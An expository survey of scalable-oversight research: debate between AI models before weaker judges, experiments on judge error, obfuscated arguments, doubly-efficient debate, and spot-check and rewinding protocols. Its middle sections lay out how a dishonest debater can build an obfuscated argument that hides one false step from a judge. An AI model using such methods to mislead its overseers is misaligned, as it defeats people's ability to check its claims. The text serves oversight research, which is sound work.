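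Shah's argument that an honest first speaker wins also depends on a rule about what counts as an objection. In Demski's example, one player breaks 2 + 2 = 4 into small steps. The other disputes none of them and argues separately that the answer is 5, so the debate can become an endless series of new claims. The cross-examination protocol avoids this by requiring Bob to name one wrong gate.

### Experiments with weak judges

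*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge whether a stronger model's answer is right. The test used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of colored grids. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer. In consultancy it also read the proposer's defense, and in debate it read messages from a critic, which was free to agree with the proposer. The proposer chose its own answer, so consultancy was not put at a disadvantage by making the proposer defend answers it thought were wrong.

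The table gives false acceptances and false rejections, in that order, as percentages of all answers. The first model named in each row is the proposer and critic, and the second is the judge.

| Models | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13.3, 10.8 | 18.3, 0.8 | 8.3, 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 16.0, 21.0 | 27.7, 2.5 | 18.5, 0.8 |
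| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 17.0, 4.7 | 16.0, 3.5 | 8.7, 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 13.0, 3.7 | 13.5, 4.6 | 13.5, 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 11.3, 13.8 | 13.3, 10.3 | 14.9, 7.5 |

On the puzzles, reading the proposer's defense made the judges more accurate overall but also more likely to accept a wrong answer. The defense made both correct and wrong answers more convincing to the Opus judge. The judge's total errors fell from 37% to about 30%, but its false acceptances rose from 16% to almost 28%, an increase that accuracy alone would not show.

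Whether debate helps depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. If the penalty is 9 points for a false acceptance and 1 for a false rejection, the Opus judge loses 165 points per 100 answers when it sees the answer alone, 252 under consultancy and 167 under debate. Debate is much better than consultancy, but with these penalties it is no better than showing the judge only the answer. For the larger Qwen pair, debate cuts the loss from 158 to 82.

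When most answers are correct, accuracy also overstates the skill of a judge that tends to agree. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, is 50%. For the larger Qwen pair, debate beat consultancy by 7.6 points in accuracy and 14.3 in balanced accuracy.

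Elasky and colleagues mainly used macro-F1, which averages the judge's scores for identifying correct answers and for identifying wrong ones. A reader objected that this measure gives higher scores to judges who split their verdicts evenly, even if they are guessing. The researchers replied that for the larger Qwen pair, a judge guessing at the same acceptance rates would have gained only about 1 point from debate, compared with the 14 they observed.

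*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a June update, added competition mathematics. Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of models and tasks. But in mathematics, consultancy was a weak baseline, because reading the proposer's defense lowered the macro-F1 score of all three judges. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with the answer alone, 0.682 under consultancy and 0.746 under debate, so the critic only made up for the loss caused by the one-sided argument.

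Debate did not help the smaller Qwen judge on either task, or the gpt-oss judge on code. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a minimum level of ability to benefit from debate, and that this level depends on the task. Judges below it summarized the critic's message instead of checking it. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one. In one case, the critic pointed out that a program failed on the input 0. The judge made up a line of code to handle that input and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

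A judge can also be too strong to benefit much from debate. When the researchers replaced the larger Qwen pair's judge with a model as strong as the critic, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3. Debate may help only judges who can check an objection but would not have found it themselves, though this is still a hypothesis because the original study had five pairs of models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar contrast between people and weaker models on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Consultancy did not help there either, with accuracy at 51.25% before and 48.75% after.

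Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't help. But nobody trained these models on the judge's verdicts, so the experiments show how much a critic's information helps the judge, not how a critic behaves once training rewards it for confusing the judge.

Elasky and colleagues also gave the judge of the programming answers a default. They told it to lean towards "correct" when in doubt, and to rule an answer wrong only if it had a specific input on which the program failed. These instructions put the burden of proof on whoever doubts the answer. Removing them, along with two other instructions, raised the larger Qwen judge's consultancy score from 0.69 to 0.77 but lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores. Since the researchers changed all four instructions at once and did not try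 telling the judge to reject when in doubt, the effect of the default is unknown.

Their figures do show how risky it would be to accept every answer the critic endorses. The Opus critic endorsed 79% of the puzzle answers, and about a quarter of those were wrong. For the other four critics, 9% to 21% of the endorsed answers were wrong. A judge who needs to be 90% sure before accepting an answer could have relied on only one of the five critics, the larger Qwen model, which barely met that threshold.

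## Ruling on an argument that nobody can refute

A critic that endorses a wrong answer has usually missed the error. With an obfuscated argument, the critic knows there is an error but can't find it, so the judge's default determines the outcome. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020) that dishonest debaters could often produce such arguments when people debated physics problems.

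### Physics debates before lay judges

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the experiments, which began at OpenAI in 2019 with people standing in for AI systems. Two people who understood a physics problem argued about its answer before a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky questions. One asks whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They later screened judges with a short test, accepting those who got all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

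At first the debaters could write whatever they liked. These debates didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject. In response, the team added rules, each aimed at a trick they had seen.

They first divided the debate into structured rounds. Each debater supports an answer with a few short claims and objects to the other's claims. One disputed claim then becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

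Short claims turned out to be ambiguous. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the claim under attack.

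*Cross-examination* prevents this by saving a copy of each AI debater at the moment it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. Because the copy was saved before the current attack, it can't choose its answer to suit the claim now in dispute. The opponent can then attack whichever claim is false under the meaning the copy gives or, if the copy's answers vary, show the judge the contradiction. For human debaters, one substitute was a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. With debaters of unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

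Another rule makes a debater give up a small part of its score to choose the next topic. Without this penalty, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question and the debate might never end. An honest debater who knows where the error is will win the points back when it gets there, but a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument won't recover them because it has no error to find. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said the team worried as much about forced draws as about dishonest wins, since debates that always end in a draw are useless.

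For the last of these rules, which concerns probabilities, the team scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewarded whoever was closer to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater would win 98 times out of 100. Under the logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on its opponent in each of those 98 cases but loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, so it falls behind by almost nine points per 100 debates.

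All these rules help an honest debater who knows where the error is, but an honest debater doesn't always know. Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She was confident that without friction it would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that faster-flowing water has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but when she switched to the honest side she couldn't find the faulty step.

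The perpetual motion argument is simpler and might have persuaded a judge. But the team wanted judges to rule on one small claim, because they thought weighing two large arguments against each other was less likely to work in fields the judge doesn't understand.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for defending an answer that may be false. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough to support the answer if the subclaim is false but assumed true. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both claims in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has many false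 assumptions to draw on.

Formal logic shows how this hides the error. Write A ⇒ F for "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose F is false and the debater wants to prove it. It picks a claim A that neither side can settle, with a 50% chance of being true, and asserts

(1) A
(2) A ⇒ F

Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, the error is in (1), and if A is true, it is in (2). The debater now picks two more such claims, B and C. It defends (1) with

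(1.1) B ⇒ A
(1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

and (2) with

(2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
(2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

In each pair, the two claims together imply the claim they support, so the critic can't object to the structure, but one of the four claims must be false.

| A | B | C | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
| False | False | Either | 1.2 |
| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
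| True | Either | False | 2.2 |

For example, if A is false and B is true, then B ⇒ A is false. Claim (1.2) is then true because its "if" part is false, and (2.1) and (2.2) are true because A ⇒ F is true. If A, B and C are independent, each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one.

The debater can split each of these claims in the same way. Ten levels of splitting produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 final claims, or *leaves*, only one of which is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding it. A single debate follows just one path through the tree, so a critic who guesses at each split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes random guessing as the critic's best response to such an argument.

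A true claim can produce a nearly identical tree. The second level replaced each claim X with Y ⇒ X and (Y ⇒ X) ⇒ X, for some uncertain claim Y. If X is true, both are true whether or not Y is. A debater who starts from a true claim and splits it this way ten times gets 1,024 true leaves. The two trees differ only in one leaf, which the judge will probably never see.

Errors aren't necessarily easier to find when an argument contains more of them. Barnes and colleagues describe a version of the prime-counting debate in which both sides know the exact total but have only estimates for smaller ranges. Suppose the dishonest debater overstates the total by 1,000. It can add about 500 to the estimate for each half, about 250 to the estimate for each quarter, and so on. After ten halvings, the excess is only about one per range, too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the estimates. If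 the two sides can count exactly only after 30 halvings, the range they end up with has about a one in a million chance of containing one of the errors.

Barnes and Christiano wrote dishonest argument trees for physics problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaw without reading every claim. A commenter pointed out that in the ball problem, the honest debater assigned the probabilities that someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false and so doubted every part equally.

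It is unclear how often such arguments would work. Barnes told Filan that the team had written several and, from looking at them, thought people could get good at writing them with practice, but had not firmly established this by experiment. The team also hadn't systematically shown the arguments to other experts, who might have found the flaws. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) later found that debates between people helped judges answer reading comprehension questions about short stories. But it acknowledges that the dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily, so its results don't rule out obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the problem seriously partly because it arose in the physics debates without anyone trying to produce it.

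### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography in which each side can say the same thing about the other's argument. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number with two large prime factors that are extremely hard to find. The debaters argue about whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater runs a test that recognizes composite numbers without factoring them, and the test classifies RSA-2048 as composite. To show that the test works, the debater claims that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test is always right about composites.

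The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. It chooses X so that a factor seems equally likely on either side. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but not which. If it could reliably tell, it could keep halving the range and find the smaller factor after about 1,000 answers, which would break the number's security. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up, the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into many ranges and claims that each contains no prime factor. At most two of those claims are false.

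The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it contains a mistake somewhere but is too long to search. As the debate continues, both arguments lead to a small claim that one side calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. That claim is always true in the honest argument, and in the dishonest one it is false only in the rare case where the debate reaches a factor.

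Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the two arguments look so different. Factoring is known to be hard, but checking the proof of a primality test is easier. The honest debater could explain this, and the judge could treat the failure to find a mistake as good evidence for the proof but almost no evidence for the claim that the ranges are empty. The judge could also learn to distrust any argument that relies on searching for factors. In the physics debates, the researchers could not find a similar way to tell which arguments to distrust. Barnes and Christiano add that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

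### Testing each default

Suppose a prover defends a claim with a long argument, and the critic replies that some step must be wrong but can't say which.

| | False claim, obfuscated argument | True claim, long sound argument |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's objection | Correct | Mistaken or dishonest |
| Steps the judge happens to check | Almost always correct | Always correct |
| Accept unless the critic finds the error | False acceptance | Correct ruling |
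| Reject if the critic insists there is an error | Correct ruling | False rejection |

Under the 2019 rules, the judge was to accept an argument as correct by default if the other debater couldn't point to a flaw in it. A prover with an obfuscated argument wins almost every time under this rule.

Rejecting on the critic's word blocks these arguments, but it also lets a dishonest critic defeat any long argument. Suppose a prover's argument has 1,000 sound steps, all of which must hold, and the critic gives each a 0.1% chance of being wrong. None of these doubts looks unreasonable on its own, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge should reject the argument. The logarithmic score barely discourages this, because doubting a true step by 0.1% lowers the critic's score by only about 0.001 points when the judge checks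 that step.

Checking more leaves raises a judge's confidence slowly. Suppose she thinks a 1,024-leaf argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false leaf. If 100 random checks find no errors, her confidence that it is sound rises from 50% to just under 53%. If a false acceptance were nine times as bad as a false rejection, she would need 90% confidence to accept the argument, and she would have to check 911 leaves to reach it. At that point, as Barnes and Christiano note, the debate is unnecessary. The debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for flaws.

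These difficulties would matter less if honest arguments were short. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments to compare with the dishonest ones. One had around 30 claims when it was less than half finished. The other had more than 20 and had reached a leaf in only one branch. One of those claims would probably have lost the debate for the honest side if a judge had ruled on it, so the honest debater would have had to restructure that part.

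The largest disagreement at any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in the claim, which Barnes and Christiano call "probably unreasonable". A layperson with ten minutes to read about buoyancy is seldom that sure. The threshold is so high because of the logarithmic score. If one debater gives the claim a probability of 99.9% and the other gives it 96%, a judge who calculates their expected scores from her own probability should prefer the first only if she is more than 98.9% sure that the claim is true.

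Rejecting every argument of this kind would be sound but would also exclude many true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept some of this loss in their 2025 protocol. It rejects arguments that small doubts can overturn, because it has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones.

### Proposed ways out

Refusing to hear arguments that look suspicious could exclude honest ones too. Obfuscated arguments are long and complicated, and they fail if any step fails, but the honest physics arguments were often like this as well. Another possible sign of obfuscation is that the argument doesn't reflect how the debater reached its belief. This may also be true of an honest expert's argument, because experts take shortcuts based on intuition. In a debate, they have to justify the shortcut to a layperson or make the full argument without it.

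A commenter on *Debate update* suggested holding a second debate about whether the argument in the first is obfuscated. The honest debater would try to show that its opponent couldn't have found an error in the argument even if there were one. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that the evidence may be hard to put into words. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy but be unable to prove it. Barnes told Filan that, as a judge of a mechanics debate, she might notice that an argument about forces looks fishy because an argument about energy would normally be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

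*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to test whether the prover could have known what it claimed. In the factoring case, the critic multiplies two primes of its own and asks a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in some range. If the copy wrongly says no, the critic can produce the factor and win. If the copy says it doesn't know, this suggests that the prover doesn't know the answer for the original number either.

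The test needs planted questions that the prover can't distinguish from real ones, and the critic can't always make them. The post gives a counterexample based on cryptographic "proof of work" puzzles, in which the solver looks for an input that makes a function produce a required output. Creating such a puzzle together with its answer is as hard as solving one. A reader also objected that the copy could answer "I don't know" to the planted question. The reply was that this would count against the prover only if the planted and original questions were similarly difficult, and that nobody yet knew how to define similar difficulty usefully.

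Another reader of *Debate update* proposed that, before the debate starts, each debater write out its full argument in language the judge can understand. The opponent could then quote any passage and demand the sentences that support it. According to the reply, this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write out. The 2023 doubly-efficient debate protocol develops this approach.

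### What limited debaters can establish

That restriction is the main conclusion Barnes and Christiano drew from the experiments. They had hoped that debaters could show an enormous argument was sound by exploring small parts of it. But Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources.

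Debaters that run in polynomial time can establish claims only for problems in the complexity class *MA*, named after Babai's Merlin and Arthur. A problem is in MA if, for every true claim, Merlin can send a single proof of polynomial length that Arthur can check in polynomial time using coin tosses. Arthur may occasionally make a mistake, and he can't ask Merlin any questions. Researchers believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE, the class covered by the original debate theorem, let alone NEXP.

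The difference comes from how much Bob can compute. In the 300-round debate about the primes below 2³⁰⁰, a Bob with realistic computing power couldn't count the primes in either half of the range. He would have to guess 300 times in a row, and the judge would learn almost nothing from his failure to reach an error. The short transcript is convincing only if Bob has already done an enormous calculation.

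Barnes and Christiano think limited debaters can still use two kinds of argument: those small enough for random checks to find a single error, and robust ones, whose conclusions are wrong only if many of their steps are. For example, if a robust argument has 1,024 steps and at least a tenth of them are false, 100 random checks have less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of missing every error. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

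Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90% sure of far more things than they could prove to a layperson with 90% confidence in a reasonable time. An AI system may similarly rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training. Barnes told Filan that the system would have to defend the rule in a debate by stating how well the rule did on each half of the training data, and the opponent would challenge whichever figure was wrong. But neither debater would remember how the rule did on each example, so the opponent would again be guessing which figure to challenge. Barnes and Christiano suggest that overseers may need ways to trust what a model has learned from data without asking it to defend each conclusion in a debate.

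## Requiring the full argument and checking parts of it

An obfuscated argument works because the prover never has to write out the parts that nobody can check. Under a stricter rule, the prover must write out the whole argument in advance, in steps small enough for a person to check, and any missing step counts as a failure. The judge still doesn't have time to read it all, so she can either rely on a second AI to point out a bad step or check steps at random. Random checks work only if a false conclusion needs many bad steps.

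### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use a second AI in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The prover claims that a set of instructions, carried out correctly, leads to the answer "yes". The opponent disputes this, and the debate has three steps:

1. The prover writes out the whole computation, which has T steps. Where a step calls for human judgment, the prover writes down what it predicts a person would answer.
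2. The opponent names one step that it considers wrong, along with the earlier lines that this step depends on.
3. The judge reads only those lines and checks the step, asking a person at most one question. If the step is right, the prover wins. If it is wrong, the opponent wins.

One of their examples is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run a particular statistical analysis. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgment. If the prover drops an inconvenient study by inventing a flaw, the opponent can point to that step, and a person has to look at only one study. If the prover left the step out, a later line would not follow from what came before, and the opponent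 could point to that line instead.

If the claim is true, an honest prover writes a correct transcript and passes the check whichever step the opponent names. If the claim is false, the correct computation ends in "no", so a transcript that ends in "yes" must contain at least one step that doesn't follow from the lines it depends on. An honest opponent finds such a step by working through the computation on its own.

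The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest AI and the judge each do a feasible amount of work. The honest AI needs on the order of T log T operations, and the log T factor comes from keeping track of its place in the computation. For a million steps, log T is about 20. The protocol needs only one human judgment, however large T is. The dishonest AI may have unlimited computing power, but that can't make a wrong step correct. In the 2018 debate theorem, the honest debater might also have needed unlimited power.

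Obfuscation fails under this protocol because the opponent never has to guess where the flaw is. In the dispute over RSA-2048, the dishonest debater asserted that ranges of numbers contained no prime factor, which neither side could check. Here it would have to write out the divisions behind each assertion. There are more than 10³⁰⁰ possible factors, so it could never finish, and a debater who submits an unfinished transcript loses. The honest debater can write out its test for composite numbers in full because the test needs only a few thousand multiplications.

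The burden of proof is still not entirely on the prover, which loses if a step is missing but wins if the opponent names a correct step. When the system is in use after training, no person takes part, and the researchers' rule is acceptance by default, which means trusting the prover's output unless the opponent objects. The theorem shows that an honest AI has a winning strategy that takes a feasible amount of computation, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that strategy.

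### Uncertain and mistaken judges

People often disagree about questions such as whether a study has a clear flaw. A second version of the protocol therefore treats each human answer as coming from a person chosen at random. The prover predicts, say, that 75% of people would see a clear flaw. The two AIs then pick "yes" with that probability, using a random number that both help generate so that neither can control the result. If the opponent challenges the prediction, the judge asks a sample of people, and the prover wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

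Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long computation, so the guarantee covers only computations that tolerate them. Suppose 1,000 people each answer a yes-or-no question, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly. The errors will hardly change the share of "yes" answers. But a computation of whether the number of "yes" answers is odd will give the wrong result about 43% of the time.

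The number K measures this sensitivity. If no prediction is off by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgments grows with K² but is "constant" in the sense that it doesn't grow with T, the length of the computation. It can still be very large. For K = 1, the formula in the proof requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because the judge has to detect a prediction that is off by a fraction of a percentage point. A tighter analysis would presumably require far fewer.

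Mistakes by the judge are a more serious problem, because one check decides the whole debate. If she would misjudge one step in 1,000, a correct transcript of a million steps contains about 1,000 steps that she would call wrong. An opponent that has learned her weaknesses can defeat a true claim by pointing to any of those steps. A dishonest prover can likewise put its false step where she would approve it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open whether debate can still work when the judge is wrong about some set of questions.

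### When the argument is too long to write out

An AI may reach a conclusion by steps that no person could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* grants that, under a standard assumption about computation, someone could translate those steps into human-checkable ones with only a polynomial increase in length. But that increase can still be large. If the AI takes 10,000 steps and the human-checkable version takes the cube of that, the prover has to write a trillion steps. A model that relies on a rule of thumb learned from its training data might need an argument as long as the data itself, in which case it loses under the strict rule even if its conclusion is right.

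The prover can write much less by expanding only the disputed part of its argument, but the opponent then has to know which part is wrong before anyone has expanded it. Suppose the argument has 1,000 large steps, each of which would take 1,000 small steps to justify to a person. The prover writes the large steps and expands only the one the opponent names, so it writes 2,000 lines instead of a million. If neither AI can tell which large step is wrong, the opponent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly, and obfuscated arguments can succeed again.

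Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have a safe way to shorten the transcript for computations that use little memory. The prover states only what the computer's memory contains halfway through. The opponent says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until a single step is left, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. This works because the opponent can run each half itself to find the error. This method shortens what has to be written and read, but the honest AI still has to run the whole human-checkable computation.

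### Why a single prover is hard to check

Classical interactive proofs need only one prover and no opponent because they use the structure of the computation. A typical protocol rewrites every step as an equation between polynomials and tests the equations at random points. This method can't replace the opponent when a step involves asking a person whether a passage is acceptable, because there is no formula for the answer.

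A result *relativizes* if it holds for every oracle. The 2018 result that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE relativizes, but the matching result for a single prover does not. Chen and colleagues cite the view of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. They also report a 2025 theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle.

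Suppose a prover claims that a competent person would approve all 1,000 passages of a contract, when that person would in fact reject passage 612. The prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if passage 612 were fine. A judge who always accepts an honest prover's true claims will therefore accept this false one unless she asks a person about passage 612. The same is true of every other passage, so to accept false claims at most 5% of the time, she must ask about each passage with a probability of at least 95%, which means at least 950 questions on average. Cryptography doesn't help, because the dishonest prover only has to imitate an honest one.

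An opponent solves the problem by pointing the judge to passage 612. Without an opponent, the judge needs another reason to think that a few questions are enough.

### Spot checks on robust computations

Chen and colleagues find such a reason in computations that tolerate some wrong answers. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the oracle's answers are 1,000 people's votes on whether a study is sound, and 700 vote "yes". Changing 200 votes would remove the majority, but changing 199 would not, so the result is robust to changes in up to 19.9% of the answers. If only 501 had voted "yes", changing one vote would be enough. Fractional block sensitivity is a related measure of how few wrong subclaims can overturn a conclusion.

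If a computation is 1% robust, a prover that wants a false result has to give wrong answers to more than 1% of the questions, and random checks can find one of them. The simplest of their protocols works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the computation, lists every question with its answer, and sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list. A cryptographic hash function produces the fingerprint in such a way that the prover can't change the list afterwards without detection, but can reveal single entries and show that they belong to it.
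2. The prover uses a standard cryptographic protocol to show that the answers on this list lead to the claimed result.
3. The judge picks entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the judge puts the same questions to a person. She rejects the claim if any answer differs or if the prover fails to reveal an entry.

The prover has to send the fingerprint before the judge reveals which entries it will check. Otherwise, the prover could give correct answers for those entries and false ones for the rest.

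If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, each random check misses with a probability below 0.99, so q checks all miss with a probability below 0.99^q. With 299 checks, the number the organizer of the conference schedule needed, this is just under 5%. The number of checks needed depends on the robustness ε, not on whether the computation involves 10,000 questions or a billion. It is 29 for a robustness of 10% and 2,995 for 0.1%. At 1%, Chen and colleagues use 200 checks, which leaves about a 13% chance of missing every wrong answer.

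Their guarantee for true claims assumes that the prover predicts human answers perfectly. An honest prover that gets 0.1% of them wrong passes all 299 checks only about 74% of the time, so the judge rejects about a quarter of its true claims, even though these mistakes are too few to affect the result. A judge who instead made 1,000 checks and allowed up to four mismatches would reject this prover about 0.4% of the time and accept a false result about 3% of the time.

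The judge's rare mistakes also affect the outcome less with random checks than in debate. A debate opponent can search for a step the judge would get wrong, while a random sample includes such steps only as often as they occur.

The fingerprint protocol protects only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that works against provers with unlimited computing power, but the judge needs much more time, and that time grows with the size of the computation. Their third protocol doesn't require robustness, but instead assumes that a low-degree polynomial describes all the oracle's answers. The judge then needs to ask only one question, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so checking a random point will almost certainly expose a false one. A database can be put into this form, but nobody knows how to do the same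 for human judgment.

### Which computations are robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a result that a few different answers would overturn doesn't mean much. This is convincing for a survey or a review of many studies, but less so for their own example, a legal contract. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses the same example to make the opposite point, that a single misplaced comma in a contract or a law can cost millions of dollars. If a contract is acceptable only when every passage is, one wrong answer about a bad passage is enough to turn a rejection into an approval.

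Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make more tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. But this doesn't help much with the contract. Suppose five people judge each of the 1,000 passages. To hide one bad passage, a prover may have to misreport only three of the 5,000 answers, or 0.06%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those three, the judge would have to check about 3,160 answers, whereas asking one person about every passage would take only 1,000. Asking more people per passage doesn't raise the fraction, because the total number of answers grows as fast as the number the prover must misreport. Redundancy would have to protect the way the answers combine, as well as each answer. Chen and colleagues list a general theory of this as an open problem.

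Computations in which early answers determine later questions are also often fragile. Under the definition of robustness, an answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question the computation actually asked. If a diagnosis follows a decision tree, a prover that lies at the first branch and answers every later question truthfully has given only one wrong answer, even if that answer leads to the wrong diagnosis.

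The judge also needs to know the instructions the prover is supposed to follow, but often she can't write them because she doesn't know how to do the task. In doubly-efficient debate, the prover can propose its own plan with a written justification, and the instructions are then to check every step of the justification and carry out the plan. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle this case with a single prover.

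### Restoring the prover to an earlier state

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with rewinding, which overseers can do to AI models but not to human witnesses. The judge can save a model's state and restore it later, and the restored model remembers nothing that happened in between.

Suppose the claimed result depends on answer 40 being "yes", but a person would say "no". A prover that can see the earlier conversation could give "yes" while the judge checks the computation and "no" when she compares its answers with a person's. To prevent this, the judge saves the prover's state as soon as it has finished its list, and restores that state before each request for an entry. Each restored copy gets only one request and has no record of the others, so its reply can depend only on which entry she asked for. The replies are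 then as fixed as a list the prover had written down in advance. Cross-examination in debate uses saved copies for a similar purpose.

The prover also records its work in an error-correcting code, which spreads any inconsistency over many positions so that the judge can check the computation without reading all of it. The judge reads a few positions, each from a freshly restored copy, and then checks a random sample of the oracle answers against the oracle. The number of oracle questions is again proportional to 1/ε. Guan and colleagues require the computation to be robust only for the input at hand, whereas the earlier protocols require robustness for every input.

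This protocol needs no cryptography, so it holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this important because AI is putting cryptographic assumptions under closer scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026 that are still under review. If correct, these results refute the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, and lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. Rewinding can also save time. In a test on an ordinary computation without an oracle, the prover ran about twice as fast with rewinding as a leading cryptographic system, partly because security settings can be less strict when the prover gets only one attempt.

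In Guan and colleagues' main experiment, the oracle is a program like the six-pixel digit recognizer from the 2018 debate experiment. To test whether an image shows a given digit, the computation queries the oracle on many random sets of six pixels and outputs whether more than half of the answers are "yes". They ran it on 50 images, varying the number of queries from 256 to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

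| | 256 questions | About 67 million questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's oracle questions | 76 | 80 |
| Judge's time, relative to running the computation | about 7,000 times as long | 0.12 times as long |
| Prover's time, relative to running the computation | about 4,800 times as long | about 59 times as long |

The judge needed a median of about 76 questions at most sizes, because the robustness of the computation stayed at around 31%. At that level, the probability that 77 random checks all miss is less than one in two trillion. Judging became faster than running the computation once the computation reached about seven million questions. With a slower oracle, such as a person, this would happen at a much smaller size than in the experiment, where each answer came from a table and took less than a billionth of a second.

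The experiment shows that the method is practical to run, but not yet that it is useful. The researchers chose images for which the computation was robust, and they point out that a judge could have estimated these majorities just as well without a prover, by sampling about as many sets of pixels herself. She would need the protocol for computations that process the answers further or use them to choose later questions. The prover was an ordinary program that followed the rules, so the experiment didn't test whether a trained model would find a way around them.

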